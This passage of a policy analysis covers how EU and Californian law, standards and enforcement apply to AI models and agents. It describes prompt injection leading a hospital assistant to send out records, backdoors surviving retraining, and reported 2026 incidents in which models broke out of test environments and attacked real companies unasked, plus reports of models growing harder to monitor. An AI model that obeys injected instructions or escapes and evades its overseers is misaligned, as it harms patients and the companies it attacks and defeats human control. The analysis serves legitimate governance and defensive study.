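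The objection is a fair criticism of the drafting, but it probably won't affect the outcome of many cases. A stranger who makes the hospital's assistant send out records has plainly altered its use, so the general duty covers the attack even if the list omits it. A bigger problem is that Article 15 binds only the system's provider, and only if the system is high-risk. The Digital Omnibus delayed it, along with the other high-risk duties, until December 2027 at the earliest.

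A general-purpose agent may be high-risk even if its provider did not design it for a particular sensitive use. Under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

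### Human oversight and the deployer's duties

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign competent supervisors, monitor the system and keep its logs. The same delay applies to these duties.

Oversight can fail if the overseer relies on the agent's own account. Most of the successful attacks in the competition left no trace in the agent's final answer. The agent's record of its actions might have revealed them, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. It would be better for the hospital's software to hold each outgoing message and show a clinician the actual recipient and attachments. A clinician who sees only a button marked "approve" has little basis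 for a decision, particularly after approving 50 harmless messages that day.

The law does not settle such details. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications. It found that researchers call for human oversight without specifying who should review the output, on what evidence, or with what power to overrule it.

The Act also does not directly require a deployer to give an agent as few permissions as possible. Gardhouse and colleagues find this light treatment concerning, because deployers choose an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings and may have the most control over it. The provider's instructions can partly fill this gap. If they limit the assistant to approved addresses, a deployer of a high-risk system must respect that limit. How strict the deployer's duty is therefore depends on those instructions.

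### How well the AI Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on the assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. All three are doubtful for an agent that gains a new tool after purchase. The hospital's drafting assistant becomes the version that sends email when someone connects it to the mail server, perhaps without the model's maker knowing.

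The Act's rules for the most capable models are more adaptable. The code of practice requires the makers of these models to test them with tools attached, as part of larger systems, and to keep assessing risk after release. Gardhouse and colleagues consider these requirements the Act's most significant response to agents that perform badly. But they doubt that filters and refusals, which work best against a single harmful request, can stop harm that builds up over many steps. Outside evaluations at fixed intervals could also miss such harm.

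Their analysis concentrates on agents that are high-risk systems and also run on a model with systemic risk, the case with the most legal protection. Neither set of duties applies to an agent that is not high-risk and uses a smaller model, so the law fits agents less well than their criticisms imply.

The Digital Omnibus improved the rules for a customer who becomes the provider of a general-purpose system by giving it a high-risk purpose. The original provider must now share documentation, known failure modes and some technical access with that customer, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

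### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, whether or not they contain AI. Manufacturers must design them with security appropriate to the risk, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates. They must also limit the ways an attacker can get into a product and the damage an incident can do. An assistant that can send any file to any address would be hard to justify under these two limits.

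Only part of the law applies so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The design requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules. It is therefore most useful when the hospital's assistant is not a medical device, which is the version the AI Act is likely to miss. A developer that sells this version as an app has to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. A product that hospitals use only through a website may count as a service and fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The same is probably true of a model that its maker offers only through an API.

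It is unclear how officials will treat prompt injection, a well-known weakness that nobody can fully repair. A literal reading of the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could keep many agents off the market. Under a more workable reading, officials would consider whether an injected instruction can do serious damage in the particular product. In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, Ludvigsen (2025) argues that when companies use language models to build security infrastructure, the models' inherent weaknesses conflict with legal duties. Ludvigsen proposes surrounding the model with other systems or, in some situations, not using one.

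### The ETSI standard

ETSI is a European standards organisation. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, names indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software. Several of its provisions bear on agents:

- Developers and system operators must make AI systems able to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs.
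- They must grant a system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assess the risk of those permissions.
- Developers must tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators must tell users.
- Operators must log what the system and its users do.

The standard's rule on permissions is more direct than anything in the AI Act. Its rule on unresolved threats also suits prompt injection, since it assumes that some weaknesses will remain and that the next company needs to know about them. The standard is less firm about human oversight, which developers and operators "should" make possible. Its provision on threat analysis mentions data poisoning and two privacy attacks but not injection, so a careless reader could cover all its examples and still overlook injection.

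EN 304 223 is voluntary. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards, but that deadline did not bind companies. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no related directive or regulation. A company that follows the standard is therefore not automatically recognised as complying with Article 15, though a hospital could make the standard a condition of purchase.

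| Rule | Who must act | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Provider of a high-risk system | Resistance to attacks | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Human oversight, monitoring, logs | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Maker of a general-purpose model | Information for downstream developers | In force, with an open-source exemption |
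| AI Act, Article 55 | Maker of a model with systemic risk | Testing and reduction of systemic risks | In force |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a connected product | Reporting; secure design | Reporting in force; design from December 2027 |
| EN 304 223 | Developers and operators | Resistance to attacks, limited permissions, logs | Voluntary |

### What the maker of an ordinary model must do

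No EU rule clearly requires makers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk tier to reduce their models' susceptibility to prompt injection. Article 53 requires them to give downstream developers a good understanding of a model's capabilities and limitations. Gardhouse and colleagues find this duty underspecified. A maker could arguably meet it with a general warning that hidden instructions may affect the model. Makers of qualifying open-source models are exempt from this duty.

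Article 55 goes further but covers only large-scale harm from models with systemic risk. The maker of such a model would have to consider whether attackers could hijack it for a major cyberattack. The theft of one hospital's records would probably not count as large-scale harm. The American frontier-model laws have a similar gap because they concern catastrophic risk from the largest models.

Compute thresholds are particularly unsuitable here because they select models that are likely to be capable, while in the competition, susceptibility depended more on how a company trained its models than on how capable they were. A small model that fails one time in 12 can run the hospital's assistant even though its maker has no duty to improve it.

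From December 2027, Article 15 may put indirect pressure on such makers, because the provider of a high-risk system will need a model that does not undermine its compliance and can choose another supplier. That pressure will not help buyers of products that are not high-risk.

### Should deployers carry the duty?

The argument for making deployers responsible for prompt injection is that they decide what an agent may do. Unlike the model's maker, the hospital knows which clinics need its records. Limits on permissions also keep working when the model changes or an attacker finds a new method. A legal duty to make models immune to prompt injection would be pointless if no maker can meet it, and a vaguer duty might encourage hospitals to trust the model and neglect their own controls. Gardhouse and colleagues accept part of this argument, acknowledging that a model's maker cannot fully foresee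 risks that arise from a particular set of tools.

But a hospital often buys an assistant whose permissions the developer has already chosen. It may be unable to change them without losing functions it paid for, and it cannot retrain the model. In the competition, one group of closely related attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so thousands of deployers would each have to defend against a weakness that a few model makers could reduce for all of them. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that American software companies have sometimes shifted security risks onto customers who had little practical control over them.

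It is better to give each party a duty it can carry out. The hospital should decide which records and recipients the assistant needs, and the developer should build the software that enforces those limits. Model makers should have to test every general-purpose model for prompt injection with tools attached, and give developers the results for each setting and number of attempts. That would cost far less than training the model. The developer of the hospital's assistant could then tell a model that fails one time in 200 from one that fails one time in 12, though neither is reliable enough to send medical records without a check.

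## What deployers and regulators can see of the model

The developer of the hospital's assistant can measure some of a model's weaknesses itself, for instance by sending the model a few thousand letters that contain hidden instructions. These tests can't show what data the model was trained on, which faults its maker already knows about, or why the maker trained it as it did. The hospital sees even less, although it is accountable to patients for the notes.

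Opacity is a separate risk because it makes a model's other faults more harmful, even though it doesn't cause them. For example, a model might sometimes drop negations, changing "no chest pain" to "chest pain" in one note out of 500. If a hospital knows this, it can tell its clinicians to look for the error. If it doesn't, the error rate is the same, but more of the errors stay in the records. A law can at least require the model's developer to disclose the faults it knows about.

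### Who receives what in the EU

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give the AI Office and national authorities its technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, if they ask for it. The maker must also give a shorter set of information to companies that intend to build a system on the model, and publish a summary of the training data.

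The shorter set must give developers a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, such as the model's intended tasks, architecture and licence, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not mention test results, such as how often the model invents facts. Developers have the better argument that makers must disclose these results anyway, because the list is only a minimum and nobody can understand a model's limitations without them. But a maker could argue that the omission means it need not disclose them, and a developer would then have to persuade the maker or the AI Office.

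The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a form that marks who should receive each item. The table combines some of the form's entries with the requirements of Article 53.

| Information | Public | Downstream developer | National authorities, on request | AI Office, on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
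| Intended uses and usage policy | No duty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of weights | No duty | Range | Range | Exact figure |
| Results of evaluations | No duty | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Training methods and goals | No duty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for the main design choices | No duty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proof that a copy is authentic | No duty | No | Yes | Yes |

The proof in the last row could be a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Developers who download a model need this proof more than officials do, but the form, oddly, does not require makers to give it to them. Makers can still publish the hash voluntarily.

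Officials do not start with much detail either. The form's recommended length is 400 words for the training process and 200 for the reasons behind the main design choices. The AI Office has to ask further questions to learn, for example, why a maker kept a doubtful data source.

The table has no column for the hospital because Article 53 gives it no right to information from the model's maker. The hospital can read what is public and ask the assistant's developer for the rest. From December 2027 at the earliest, providers of high-risk systems will also have to give their customers instructions for use. If the hospital's own programmers had built the assistant on the model's API, the hospital would count as a downstream developer and could ask the model's maker for information directly.

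### Asking for more

A company that follows the code must also answer questions from developers who need the answers to understand the model or comply with the Act. It must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, and may protect trade secrets. The developer of the hospital's assistant could therefore ask how often the model obeys hidden instructions when it can send email.

If the maker refuses, the developer can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened on 31 July. A complaint may alert the AI Office to a secretive maker but does not guarantee the developer an answer. Most developers would probably get results faster by threatening to change supplier, if a comparable one exists.

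National authorities also have to get a model's documentation indirectly. If the assistant is a high-risk medical device and begins to leave allergies out of notes, the national authority can examine the product, but it must ask the AI Office to request the model's documentation from the maker. Under the code, the request may cover only items strictly necessary for the authority's work. This arrangement spares makers from answering the same question for 27 countries, but it adds some delay, during which the faulty assistant may still be in use.

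### California's public reports

California's SB 53 relies more on publication than the EU code, under which the full risk report goes to the AI Office. Anyone, including a hospital in Europe, can read SB 53's report on each new frontier model, which includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk are also public.

The documents required by California's SB 53 contain little about the faults that matter to a hospital. A model that invents symptoms, for example, does not pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The law also gives downstream developers no right to further information.

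European law requires makers to disclose more of the information that a developer needs, while Californian law makes more of its required disclosures public. A hospital would gain most from a rule that did both by requiring makers to publish their models' known limitations and error rates. This would reveal some weaknesses to attackers, which justifies leaving out working attacks but not withholding how often a model misreports a symptom.

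### A map of 33 provisions

Batzolis and colleagues argue that regulators generally see least of the stages where the most important decisions are made. They divide the life cycle into 32 stages: six for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and twelve for the application. A new stage starts wherever the likely attackers, the exposed material or the kind of access changes. For example, they separate supervised fine-tuning from training on human preferences because someone who writes example answers can poison the first, while someone who ranks answers can poison the second.

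They then took provisions from the EU AI Act, NIST's risk management framework, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. They assigned each provision to the stage where the activity it governs takes place, and separated provisions that shape decisions, such as which data to use or what behaviour to train for, from those that produce evidence, such as documents, logs and reports.

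Their table ties 33 provisions to particular layers:

| Where the provisions apply | Shape decisions | Produce evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model | 10 | 1 |
| From the release of the model onward | 0 | 22 |

Information can be lost at each of the three handovers between layers. The data team should give the model team records of where the data came from and who consented to its use, but no outsider checks that the records are complete. Batzolis and colleagues think the second handover, when the maker releases the model, matters most because no one can later fill gaps left in the documentation at that point.

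They conclude that a company could make decisions about data and training that no one verified and still meet every later requirement. They also describe enforcement at the data and model layers as "absent", whereas breaches at the later layers can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

### Is enforcement really absent?

The 33 provisions are weak evidence for that conclusion, partly because most of them are not law. By a count of the table, 13 come from the AI Act and 20 from voluntary NIST and ISO documents. Only four of the 11 early provisions are EU law. The 20 voluntary provisions can't show where enforcement is missing, because no regulator enforces a voluntary standard at any stage. Batzolis and colleagues also call the table a representative excerpt, so the full mapping could give different proportions.

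The way Batzolis and colleagues sort the provisions is also open to dispute. Their text describes the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models as producing evidence. Two of those duties, the training-data summary and the testing required by Article 55, are among the 11 early provisions, so by that description at most nine of the 11 shape decisions. Conversely, their table lists Article 14, on human oversight, as producing evidence, although it requires providers to design systems so that people can stop them. The researchers acknowledge that their mapping is interpretive and that other analysts might place some provisions differently, but they expect the main pattern to hold.

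This pattern holds less well for the law now in force. Nine of the 13 entries from the AI Act belong to the rules for high-risk systems, which will not apply before December 2027. The other four already apply. Two of them, the training-data summary and the Article 55 duties, fall at the early stages, while the maker's documentation and the Article 50 transparency duties fall at later stages.

The claim about fines is also out of date. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, sets the same maximum fine for model makers, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

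No EU rule routinely requires outside verification of a maker's data or training goals before a model is released. The Commission can investigate those choices, but it first needs to select a model and have a reason to investigate it, and by then the maker may have finished training. If the investigation finds poisoned data, the maker may have to retrain the model, whereas a company can often add a missing log to a product within weeks.

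### The Commission's powers over model makers

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now use four powers against makers of general-purpose models.

Under *Article 91* (European Commission edition), the Commission can ask a model's maker for the documentation that the Act already requires and anything else it needs to judge whether the maker complies. The Commission must state the purpose and deadline of each request and warn of the fines for wrong or misleading answers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can fine a maker for refusing a request without proving any other breach.

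Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it requested is not enough to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, but only if the model is among the most capable. In both cases, it must first consult the board of member states.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the maker's own employees have. They can also require the maker to switch off logging of their activity. With logging off, the maker could not collect the officials' test questions and train its next model to pass them.

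An investigator with access to the model's weights could scan them for backdoors or test the model without its filters, which a hospital and most downstream developers cannot do.

The third power is to order changes. A recital of the Act (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024) mentions measures to reduce systemic risk and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. It can keep a model off the market while it investigates if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

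Finally, the Commission can fine a maker that has broken the rules, refused information or access, or ignored an order, whether deliberately or through negligence. The ceiling is:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% × worldwide annual turnover

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, and the two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the ceiling is 30 percent of turnover, although the fine has to be proportionate. The maker gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the breach to impose a fine.

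### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then. The office assumed that makers had already worked out which rules apply to them, written their documentation, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. It also asked makers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

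Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how makers protect their models from theft, whether by people or by an AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with security advice from outsiders
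- how they monitor the use of a model after release

More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with the copyright rules. These included makers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. Virkkunen did not name any company, and said that some makers had not received the security questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

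Most of these questions concern the precautions a maker takes around a finished model. Apart from the questions about copyright and training-data summaries, none of the published topics concerns the choice of data or training goals, which Batzolis and colleagues consider the most consequential decisions. The Commission has the power to ask about those decisions, so its choice of topics reflects its priorities after a summer of break-ins.

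The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was "high time" for makers to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

In October it became public that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the break-ins during their tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Euronews article, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), raises the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment, which is most doubtful for models not yet on sale.

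By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions, according to a Rapporteur report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If makers can no longer tell what their own models are doing, the documents they give to officials will be less informative too.

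The Commission was still gathering information at that point and has apparently not yet fined a maker or ordered a change to a model. The lack of penalties after four months doesn't show that enforcement is weak, because the Commission has to request information before it can evaluate most models. Its response if a maker gives poor answers will be a better test of its enforcement.

### California's means of enforcement

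California has fewer ways than the EU to find out whether a company's documents are true. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, but it gives no state office the power to evaluate a model or order its withdrawal. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is about 300 times California's maximum for a single violation, although several violations could add up in California. Under the state's interpretation, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its July break-in.

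Officials there can still compare what a company publishes with the confidential summaries it sends about internal use. A conflict between the two may be evidence of a false statement. Neither document would reveal a fault that the company had missed or had left out of both.

### Who does the checking

When the Commission's powers took effect, the unit that uses them had 36 people, according to Stan. That is about one person for each company that received questions about copyright. The stricter duties apply to far fewer companies. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed there would be 5 to 15. If the whole unit worked only on these companies, it would have about two to seven people for each. A leading company can release several models in a year, and a thorough evaluation of one model may take a team weeks.

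The Commission can hire independent experts, but the best-qualified ones often work with the companies they would have to examine. Before it appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with a model maker in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude the expert, but if the Commission applied the test strictly, it might lose many of the evaluators who know the newest models best. It can also appoint members of the Act's scientific panel directly.

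Other people can tell the AI Office what to investigate. 高 describes a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI companies, as well as the channel for downstream developers and a complaints tool for the public. Whistleblowers may be the most useful source on training data, because only insiders know what a maker collected and which warnings it ignored.

The office will need such help, as companies have not been eager to volunteer information. In March 2026, an official said that some smaller makers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated, even over the mandatory training-data summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on what makers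 declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as those about a company's compute use and evaluation results.

Compute would be easier to verify than evaluations, because officials could compare a maker's figure with its records of chips and electricity. To verify an evaluation, they would have to repeat it on the same version of the model with the same tools and safeguards. The Commission now has the legal right to the access this requires, but it also needs enough engineers to use that access before the maker replaces the model with a newer one.

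## Should the law target the model, the use or the company?

Regulators such as the AI Office have few engineers, so they need to know where to look first. A law could direct them to the largest models, to risky uses of any model, or to the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Most advocates of each approach accept some role for the others and disagree mainly about which should come first.

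### Regulating the model

The Berryville Institute calls it folly to control use without controlling design. It also wrote that makers "should be held accountable for the risks they have brought into the world", as Dark Reading reports. Customers do not escape those risks by training a purchased model further, which Gary McGraw says in TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* only hides them more deeply. The poisoning experiments support him, since one backdoor survived further training on clean data.

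European governments argued over this question in late 2023, while negotiating the EU AI Act. Germany, France and Italy proposed exempting foundation models from binding rules and relying on codes of conduct and model cards. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* opposed this. It argued that a flaw in one foundation model can spread to every product built on it, and that the companies building those products can hardly trace it. If the law put the whole burden on those companies, the model's maker would have little reason to design proper safety controls. The European Digital SME Alliance made the same complaint on behalf of 45,000 businesses. The institute also doubted voluntary codes, because the Commission had been powerless to stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's code on disinformation. The final Act kept binding duties for model makers.

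Jérémie Harris gave a Canadian parliamentary committee a more practical reason, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He argued that nobody can list every use of a system like ChatGPT, so regulating uses one at a time would not keep up with the more extreme risks.

Model-level rules are best suited to risks from training data, because only the model's maker chooses that data. They are least suited to risks from injected instructions and permissions, since imposing a duty on the maker doesn't control which records a hospital's assistant can open.

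Rules that target the model can block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that detailed knowledge of virology could help someone build a biological weapon or develop a vaccine. A rule that removed this knowledge from a model would prevent the model from helping with either. A commentary in *Fortune* (2026) also objects that no test before release can cover every tool and setting, particularly tools that do not exist yet.

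Defenders of model-level rules reply that they never asked for those rules alone. Berryville wants regulators to turn to downstream use afterwards, and the Future of Life Institute expects application developers to deal with the risks of their own products. The institute adds that a more accurate and robust model makes every application more reliable. The prompt injection competition supports this claim, because some models resisted attacks far better than others, but even the best model does not remove a dangerous permission.

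### Regulating the use

The IEEE Spectrum essay *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* takes the opposite position. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but legislators don't write special laws on how to make hammers. The firm argues that rules on model development would burden small companies without changing whether a criminal is liable for fraud.

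Jeremy Howard, whose statement Willison (2024) reproduces, argues that a model's creator cannot prevent all harmful use of it, just as a web browser's developer cannot. If the law made creators liable for that use, only big businesses with large legal teams could afford to build models. Howard would instead regulate high-risk applications, such as those in health care and criminal justice.

In reply to the hammer comparison, the Future of Life Institute argues that few other products can give people instructions for making malware or spreading a pathogen, and that limits on developing and distributing a technology can reduce the harm from its misuse. The worry about small companies is also weaker now, because the main duties in California's and New York's laws apply only to large developers. Howard's point about liability is harder to answer, because one large lawsuit could ruin a small developer.

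Rules on use can burden far more companies than rules on models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a person's access to jobs or to services such as insurance. It defined "decision" so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. A narrower definition, like the one in Colorado's new law, avoids much of this problem.

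Rules on use work best against risks from injected instructions and permissions. For example, a hospital that limits what its assistant can send is safer whichever model it buys. These rules are least effective against theft of a model's weights, because a thief who copies them has not yet put the model to any regulated use and is unlikely to obey the rules afterwards.

Supporters can correctly reply that theft, hacking and fraud are already crimes, whatever tool the criminal uses, but those laws help only if the police can identify the offender and bring a case. Curl and Rozenshtein note that foreign adversaries and anonymous attackers are often beyond the reach of the courts. To cover those cases, a law has to apply earlier, to someone the courts can reach.

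### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024, California nearly adopted a demanding model-level law, SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of at least $100 million. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million. They would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

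Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored small, specialised models that might prove just as dangerous as large ones, so it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used that system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

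The objection about small models has held up well. OpenAI's o1-mini, also from 2024, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

The objection about basic functions is weaker. The bill's duties concerned catastrophic harm, and a company that sells access to a general model cannot assume that every customer will use it for basic tasks like sorting email. Some may try to write malware with it.

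Newsom did not reject model-level rules in principle. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might need its own law if Congress did nothing. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and takes no more account of where people use a model. The main difference is that SB 53 requires published frameworks and reports from large developers, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of care. The severity of the duties therefore seems to have mattered more to him than the level at which they applied.

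### Can a model be safe by itself?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue for looking beyond the model because it usually lacks the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

A phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open a link can have the same text as an ordinary work email. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Disinformation raises a similar problem, because even a perfectly truthful model could help a propagandist. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones.

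In "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, belong where attackers use a model's output. They still want experts to attack models before release, but to give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer has little incentive to discover a danger that it cannot fix.

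Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse. They accept that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, and they treat memorised copyrighted text as another exception. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements in either direction do not help. Given Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions, the two positions are closer than the titles suggest.

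AI agents have since weakened the phishing example. If one agent researches the victim, writes the email and builds the fake login page, the harmful part is among the model's tasks, so it has grounds to refuse. An attacker can still divide the work between several accounts, so refusals make the attack more work but don't prevent it.

The argument doesn't cover the break-ins of 2026, because no user had asked the models to attack real companies. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor also judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws automatically. That judgement needs revisiting now that an open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, can exploit most of the flaws in its maker's test.

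### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want a law's coverage to depend on the developer. In their sample wording, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company's duties would then apply to all its risky activities, whether or not they involve a particular model. They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House's science and technology office.

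Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI development is more like banking than drug manufacturing. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous, so regulators can approve each product. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank.

Part of their case is that a model's training compute is becoming hard to count. Officials would have to decide whether to include a failed training run, or the compute that produced synthetic data. A company might also use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train a powerful successor below the threshold. A finished model often performs better when given more computing time for each question, which a training threshold does not capture. A trigger based on dangerous behaviour would avoid the counting but would reward companies for not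 looking for such behaviour.

Some risks do not come from any one model. A spy could steal a new training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. A capable agent without knowledge of pathogens could also work with a weaker model that has it. A rule based on evaluating each model separately would miss the danger of combining them.

Regulating the company also avoids the question of when an updated model becomes a new one. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, with additional reports on major decisions in between, regardless of whether it called a model new or updated.

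This approach suits cases like the break-ins during Anthropic's tests. A misconfigured test environment partly caused them, and one of the models was for internal research only. A duty to run tests safely would have applied regardless of that model's size or release plans.

Company-level rules work best against theft of the weights, because preventing it depends on staff, buildings and computer networks as a whole. They work worst for injected instructions and permissions, because the hospital and the small company that built its assistant will never reach a threshold of $1 billion in AI research spending.

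Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that their proposal allows some rules on use. They also expect the most widely used systems to come from the largest developers, and they count prompt injection among the risks those companies would have to monitor continuously. This answer works well for ChatGPT but poorly for a specialised product that a small company builds and a hospital configures.

A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and an attempt would be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier. A spending test also covers laboratories that run on investors' money and have too little revenue to meet California's revenue test.

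Cheap but dangerous models are a more serious problem. DeepSeek-V3 showed how little compute a strong model can need, so a developer might reach a dangerous capability while spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if such capabilities spread widely. They favor investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure and argue that frontier companies would still need rules of their own.

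### When a rule for one company lets another relax

A rule that binds one company can change how much another does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with game theory. Their game has a maker, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it to a particular field. It runs as follows:

1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for the maker, the specialist or both.
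2. The companies agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The maker raises safety from zero to a level m.
4. The specialist raises it from m to the final level s.

Either company can withdraw, and then both earn nothing. In the simplest version, which leaves out performance, their profits are:

maker's profit = d × r × s − a × m²

specialist's profit = (1 − d) × r × s − b × (s − m)²

Here d is the maker's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and a and b set the companies' costs. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

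Suppose that r, a and b are all 1 and the companies share revenue equally. Without regulation, the maker stops at a safety level of 0.25 because going further would cost it more than it would earn. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason, which brings the product to 0.50.

Now suppose the regulator requires a level of 0.49 from the specialist alone. If the maker does nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.49 itself, and it will, because it still makes a tiny profit:

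0.5 × 0.49 − 0.49² ≈ 0.005

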